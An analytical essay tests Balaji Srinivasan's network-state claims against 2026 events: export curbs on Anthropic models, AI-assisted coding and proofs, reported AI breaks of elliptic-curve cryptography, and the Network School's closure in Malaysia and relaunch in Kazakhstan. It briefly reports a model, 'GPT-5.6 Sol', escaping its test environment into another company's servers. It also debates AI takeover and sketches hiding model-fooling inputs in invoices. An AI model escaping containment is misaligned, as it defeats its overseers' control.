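The US government showed its control over closed models in June 2026. The Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend public access to its Mythos-class models on national security grounds, and the suspension lasted more than two weeks, according to The News International's *US lifts export ban on Anthropic's powerful Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted its export restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June after a security review, Miller reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

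Commercial pressure may keep such restrictions short. Developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up, as Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), argued, so each week of delay is expensive. He added that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve only the companies that Washington approves. But a government willing to accept the cost could impose such restrictions again.

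Developers also set their own limits. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, announced two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is generally available, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. A startup society that wanted to use Mythos to look for flaws in its own wallet software would first have to convince Anthropic that it qualified.

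Some models don't reach customers. Epoch's data include an "AI co-mathematician" that Google DeepMind had not released, and Epoch warns that unreleased models could make the true gap larger than its estimate. A community can compare its open-weight model only with the closed models that developers choose to show.

Open-weight models face fewer controls than closed ones. A voluntary White House framework for reviewing cyber risk covers some closed models but reportedly not open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This might not last, since officials have considered restricting American companies' use of Chinese models. A ban would be hard to enforce against someone who already had a copy, but it could stop an American cloud company from running the model for a community that lacked the hardware.

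### Small teams and independent agents

Small teams can do more than they could when Srinivasan wrote his essay. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the move took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. A startup society with two or three good engineers could attempt software that would once have been far beyond it. But Claude is a closed model that runs in the cloud, so Sumner's project shows what a small team can do with a frontier developer's permission. A team using only open-weight models might do less.

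The Bun port is also relevant to Srinivasan's claim that AI works only "middle-to-middle". In the June 2025 version of that claim, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Balaji on AI* (2025), he concluded that businesses would spend more on prompting and verifying.

Fermat's Last Theorem is a harder test of the claim. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. A person still chose the goal and directed the work, but software checked every step, so nobody had to verify the proof line by line. Srinivasan called combining guesswork with strict logic an open research problem, but the combination now works, at least in formal mathematics.

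Most work is harder to check. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. This fits Srinivasan's description fairly well, although the figure doesn't show how much work the humans did, since a short instruction and a day of rewriting might both count. The other 12% also contradicts any claim that AI never works end to end.

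More autonomous AI agents would help a community with few skilled people, since each of those people could direct more agents. They would probably help a rich organisation even more, because if agents need little supervision, what a group can do depends less on its members' skill and more on how many agents it can afford to run.

### Would many AIs balance one another?

Srinivasan expects a balance of power between groups of people with AIs. Labenz objected in the Cognitive Revolution interview that independent AIs might replace people as the main drivers of history, through their behaviour and interactions. Many such AIs might still balance one another, but nothing guarantees that the result would suit humans.

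Srinivasan replied that computers can't reproduce without people to build and maintain them. Even Bitcoin, which no one controls, needs constant human support. To act on the physical world, an AI would have to direct either large numbers of people, who are hard to control, or agile robots, which did not exist in 2023. This is a good argument against a sudden takeover by software alone, but it is weaker as a long-term guarantee because robots can improve and people often work for an organisation without knowing its aims.

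He also suggested that people could disable a hostile AI with adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a model fail. Researchers at FAR AI, a safety organisation, had beaten a superhuman Go program with a strategy that a good human player would easily defeat. Srinivasan conjectured that "open weights means safety", because anyone with a model's weights can search for inputs that break it.

The weakness is real, and Labenz agreed that no known architecture was robust. But an input that fools an AI is useful only if someone can get it to the AI in time, and the strongest models are closed. The weakness also exposes small communities to attack. If Keto Kosher ran a well-known open-weight model, an attacker could download the same model, find an input that fooled it and hide that input in a supplier's invoice.

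GPT-5.6 Sol's escape complicates both positions. The model broke out of its test environment and into another company's servers without robots or human followers. But it still ran on hardware that people owned and could switch off, so it was far from the independence Labenz feared.

The arguments that there will be several strong AIs are better than the arguments that those AIs will keep each other in check. Millidge (2026) argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that many AIs are more likely than one dominant system, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware is hard to scale and competitors are closely matched. But according to Epoch, labs with more computing power can run more AIs to speed up their own research, which could widen their lead over the next few years.

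In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin called polytheistic AI interesting but probably unstable. His evidence came from Ethereum, whose developers have tried to stop any one program or company from dominating the network. The share of the most popular program for running the network fell from above 70% to under 45%, but only because people worked together to reduce it.

Buterin thought the balance would be harder to keep with superintelligent AIs. The strongest might improve itself and pull ahead quickly, and nobody could restore the balance once AIs were more powerful than people. Even if the balance held, he wrote, humans might end up as pets. Srinivasan's case relies on competition to produce a balance without anyone arranging it. Competition alone had not been enough in Ethereum, even with a community that wanted decentralisation and no superintelligence involved.

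## Can cryptography and mobility protect a community from states?

Srinivasan relies on cryptography to restrain AI and to keep a community's money and records out of a government's reach. His 2025 essay says AI "provably" can't solve cryptographic equations. That claim was too strong when he wrote it, and by December 2026 even a weaker version was in doubt.

### What mathematicians have proved

A Bitcoin private key is a random number, *k*, of up to 256 binary digits. To get the matching public key, a wallet computes *Q = kG*, which means adding a fixed point *G* to itself *k* times. *G* lies on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together by a geometric rule. Shortcuts let the wallet compute *Q* in a fraction of a second. Working backwards from *Q* to *k* is called the discrete logarithm problem. The best published method for ordinary computers needs about 2^128 steps,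 which would take a machine doing a billion billion steps a second roughly ten trillion years.

However, that figure is only for the best published method. A proof of security would have to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, and no widely used public-key system has such a proof. Cryptographers usually prove something conditional, such as that nobody can forge a particular kind of signature if the discrete logarithm problem is hard. That condition is called a hardness assumption. Sabin and Olson (2026) explain in *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it* that people trust most modern encryption because decades of human attempts to break it have failed. Those failures are good evidence that human mathematicians can't break it, but weaker evidence that AI can't.

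Srinivasan himself acknowledged that some of his argument would fail if P equalled NP, which is still an open question. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs addressing a related problem, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he now felt a proof that P does not equal NP was near, according to Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*.

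Even a proof that P does not equal NP wouldn't justify the word "provably". It would show that some problems are much harder to solve than to check, but the discrete logarithm problem might not be one of them. A proof that P equals NP would be worse for Srinivasan's argument in theory, though the method it gave for solving these problems could still be too slow to use.

### RSA, elliptic curves and the December warning

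RSA, an older system that still protects much of the internet, depends on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into two primes. In 2020 researchers factored an 829-bit RSA challenge number, and standards bodies already treat 1,024-bit keys as too short.

Progress in factoring is weak evidence about Bitcoin's security, because Bitcoin, like most blockchains, signs transactions with elliptic-curve keys, and the best factoring methods don't work on elliptic curves. A 256-bit elliptic-curve key is supposed to be about as strong as a 3,072-bit RSA key.

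More serious news came on 2 December. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that American security agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to remove several methods, including some that cryptocurrencies use. It didn't say that anyone had broken them. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also urged organisations to upgrade. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a private briefing, told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

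Outsiders have had to guess at the details. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The security expert Bruce Schneier said a reliable source told him that someone had broken one such curve, P-256. He added that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than other people do. They might use it for an attack that is faster than expected but still far from practical.

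Bitcoin uses a different curve, secp256k1. A Bitcoin security consortium said there was no public attack (채, 2026, *비트코인 secp256k1 곡선, 펜 플롯 작품으로 재탄생…출처 불분명 상수 없는 곡선*). If the discovery exploits a peculiarity of P-256, Bitcoin may be safe. But Valsorda's list also includes Curve25519, which has a quite different design, so he seems to suspect a more general attack.

Even the replacements aren't certain to be secure. The government's new standards are meant to resist quantum computers, and the main ones rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Days before the warning, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography. The attack has no practical consequences today, but Anthropic said it lowered the company's long-term confidence in this kind of system. The NSA left the lattice standards unchanged, and Valsorda thinks they are fine.

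Srinivasan treats cryptography as a fixed limit on AI, but it now looks as if defenders will have to keep improving it to stay ahead. The discoveries don't mean that an AI can now empty Bitcoin wallets. The timing also favours large states, because the companies took their discoveries to the US government, while the public, including anyone running a startup society, learned only that there was a problem. Schneier reported that OpenAI was telling its researchers to stop working on cryptography, and he thought this would help for a few months, until open models caught up. The spread of AI that Srinivasan welcomes would then make the attack available to everyone.

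### Will blockchains harden first?

Srinivasan expects attacks to harden public blockchains before other systems. This is plausible when the weakness is faulty code, because after a thief exploits a bug, developers fix it and others can learn from the loss.

A mathematical break is harder to recover from, because every owner has to move their coins to a new kind of key. Nobody can move the coins of owners who have lost their keys. Bitcoin's users would also have to agree on the new system and on what should happen to the coins left behind. Leaving would be little help to anyone who disagreed, since a copy of Bitcoin that kept the broken signatures would be worth very little. They would have to argue their case to the other users, which is what Hirschman called voice.

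Hours after the warning, the owners of four wallets that had been inactive since Bitcoin's first year moved 50 bitcoin from each to newer address formats, according to a CoinDesk report quoted by Tsai. Many of the earliest addresses show the public key. Many later ones give an attacker less information because they show only a scrambled version of the key until the owner spends the coins.

For Keto Kosher, messages might be a bigger worry than money. The members could move their savings to new keys in time. But the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and the members can't re-encrypt health records that someone has already copied.

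Thieves have rarely needed new mathematics to steal cryptocurrency. The analysis company Chainalysis estimated that they stole about $3.4 billion of it in 2025. About $1.5 billion of that came from one attack on the exchange Bybit, which the FBI attributed to North Korea. The attackers tampered with the wallet software that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers, so the staff unknowingly approved the theft with their own valid keys. A startup society has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since a few people probably control its treasury and rely on the same software to approve transfers.

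### What a key can't lock

If the software is good and the mathematics is sound, cryptographic keys can protect a balance, a private message or a record that nobody should alter, because all three are information. A government that wants any of them has to get hold of the key or its owner.

Land is different because the police will follow the national land registry, even if a society's blockchain records a member as the owner of a flat and the registry lists someone else. A smart lock may open only with the member's key, but a locksmith can still remove it. A "cryptographic passport" gets its holder into the community's buildings, but the host country decides who crosses its border. A jailed member also has a strong reason to hand over a key, even if guessing it would take trillions of years.

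Srinivasan doesn't deny this, and it is partly why his definition ends with diplomatic recognition. The difficulty comes in the years before recognition, when a community has buildings and residents but no treaty. His Network School was at that stage in 2026.

### The Network School in Malaysia

Srinivasan opened the Network School in September 2024 in a hotel in Forest City, a largely empty development on reclaimed land in the Malaysian state of Johor, close to Singapore. He planned a first term of three months for about 150 people. By 2026 it was a place for remote workers and startup founders to live and work together, and memberships started at $1,500 a month, according to The Straits Times' *Network School premises in Johor’s Forest City closed* (2026).

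On 14 July 2026 social media users alleged that Israeli citizens had taken part in Network School using passports from other countries. Malaysia has no diplomatic relations with Israel. AsiaOne's *Malaysia revokes licence of Network School in Forest City* (2026) reports that immigration officers inspected the school and found that its members had valid travel documents. That finding doesn't settle the allegation, because an Israeli with a second nationality can hold a valid passport from that other country. But officials had not announced any finding that the school broke immigration law.

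Srinivasan sought an agreement with the government, but on 21 July the city council revoked the operating company's business licence and ordered it to stop all activities from the next day. The council's stated reasons were more mundane than the allegations. It said that the company had broken its licence conditions and was not using the premises as the office the council had approved. By the following morning, a closure notice was on the main entrance and the signs had been removed or covered. Some members cut their stay short and went home, according to CNA's *'Hopes dashed'* (2026).

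It is hard to know how much the licence breaches mattered by themselves. The school had been open for almost two years, but the council acted a week after the allegations, so political pressure probably explains the timing. Srinivasan's book contributed to that pressure, as some social media users argued that his plan for communities separate from existing states threatened Malaysia's sovereignty. Johor's chief minister, Onn Hafiz Ghazi, said that no investor stood above "the sovereignty of the country's laws", and he told agencies to look more closely at companies' funding, ownership and even the "narratives" they promote.

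This is awkward for any startup society that follows the book. It needs an ambitious cause to attract members and should say early on that it hopes to become a country, but a host government can read those public statements too.

### Kazakhstan

The school had another host almost at once. On 22 July, the day the closure took effect, Astana TV's *Қазақстанда Network School алғашқы кампусын ашу жоспарлануда* (2026) reported that Kazakhstan's ministry of AI and digital development had signed a memorandum with the school and that a first campus was planned. Governments seldom negotiate a memorandum in a day, so the talks had probably begun before the school lost its licence.

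Network School Kazakhstan officially launched in early September at Alem.ai, an AI centre in the capital, with the deputy prime minister present, according to Astana TV's *Network School Астанада ресми түрде іске қосылды* (2026). Kemelova's *Tokayev Meets Network School Founder, Welcomes Launch of Kazakhstan Branch* (2026) reported that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev met Srinivasan on 4 November and welcomed the launch. Tokayev also awarded him the Order of Dostyk, second class, a state decoration, according to Брынюк's *Президент наградил орденом основателя Network School Баладжи Шринивасана* (2026).

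By December the school had a working relationship with a government at the highest level, which it had failed to get in Malaysia. But the relationship is much more modest than sovereignty. The memorandum covers AI, innovation, technology businesses and "human capital", meaning skills and education. Kazakhstan wants the school to bring in foreign engineers, companies and investment. Astana TV mentions that a testing ground for new kinds of international technology community is eventually possible. That is closer to Srinivasan's aims, but the government would still control it.

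The Astana International Financial Centre, one of the organisations at the launch, has its own court and its own commercial law, based on English law. Kazakhstan has therefore already let a small area run on different rules to attract investment, which suggests how much autonomy it might allow. But Kazakhstan created that area and can change the arrangement.

### Próspera's stronger legal position

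Próspera, a privately run city on the Honduran island of Roatán, started with far more legal protection than the Network School. A 2013 law allowed special zones with their own regulations, taxes and ways of settling disputes. Honduras's congress repealed the law in 2022, and the company behind Próspera filed an international arbitration claim for nearly $10.8 billion under a trade agreement between the United States and Central American countries. Honduras's Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional in September 2024. In February 2025 the arbitration tribunal let the claim continue, rejecting Honduras's argument that the company should have gone through the local courts first. A treaty claim of this size gives a government a good reason to negotiate, and the Network School had no such claim. But the company can hope to win little besides money, and it can bring the claim only because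 states signed a treaty.

### Dependence or exit?

The Malaysian closure suggests that the community depended on its host for everything that made it a physical place. A city council, a fairly minor part of a state, closed it with a licensing decision and a day's notice. The members' wallets and private keys were irrelevant because the council was not trying to take their money.

Srinivasan can answer that this is how exit is supposed to work. He never claimed that a startup society could defy a government, and he told his audience in 2013 that he didn't want to fight one. A network state has property in many countries so that it can survive losing some of it. The school lost one site and launched in another country about six weeks later. If governments compete for engineers and investors, the move hurts Malaysia and helps Kazakhstan, and other governments may notice.

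I'd be misleading to treat these readings as equal for everyone involved.

The organisation moved quickly, but the move was harder for its members. Someone who chose Forest City because it is next to Singapore gains little from a branch in Astana, and those who went home returned, at least temporarily, to the countries they had been trying to leave. Exit also worked partly because Kazakhstan wanted what the school offered. A community built around a diet, such as Keto Kosher, might interest fewer governments.

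We can't learn much about AI from either reading. The dispute was about passports, politics and the permitted use of a building, and a better model on every member's laptop wouldn't have changed the council's decision. AI didn't cause the closure either, for instance by helping Malaysia track the members. The episode is a test of whether a community can be independent on someone else's territory. Testing Srinivasan's claim about AI would require comparing similar communities with and without their own AI systems, to see whether those with them relied less on outside services or could move more easily.

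### Founders and the cost of leaving

In his 2022 review of the book, *What do I think about network states?*, Vitalik Buterin was sympathetic to the idea and thought people could like it without accepting Srinivasan's theory of history. But he raised two objections that bear on the closure. He thought the book put too much emphasis on founders, and he took seriously the worry that network states would mostly serve the wealthy.

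Srinivasan defends relying on founders by arguing that members choose whom to follow and can leave. A founder can also negotiate quickly, and a committee of remote workers would probably have taken longer to reach a deal with Kazakhstan. But the community's safety then depends heavily on one person's reputation. In Malaysia, people who had joined for the gym and the company of other programmers lost their homes partly because of what their founder had written.

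The objection about wealth is harder to answer. A year at the Network School cost at least $18,000 ($1,500 a month), more than the world's average income per person. Srinivasan could reply that this is cheap compared with rent in San Francisco, that prices may fall as more communities compete, and that poor people have always emigrated, as his father did. But emigrants usually move once and then settle. A community that may have to change countries at a day's notice needs members who can pay for the next flight and get the next visa. People with little money and weak passports are the least able to do that, even though they often have the most to gain from leaving.
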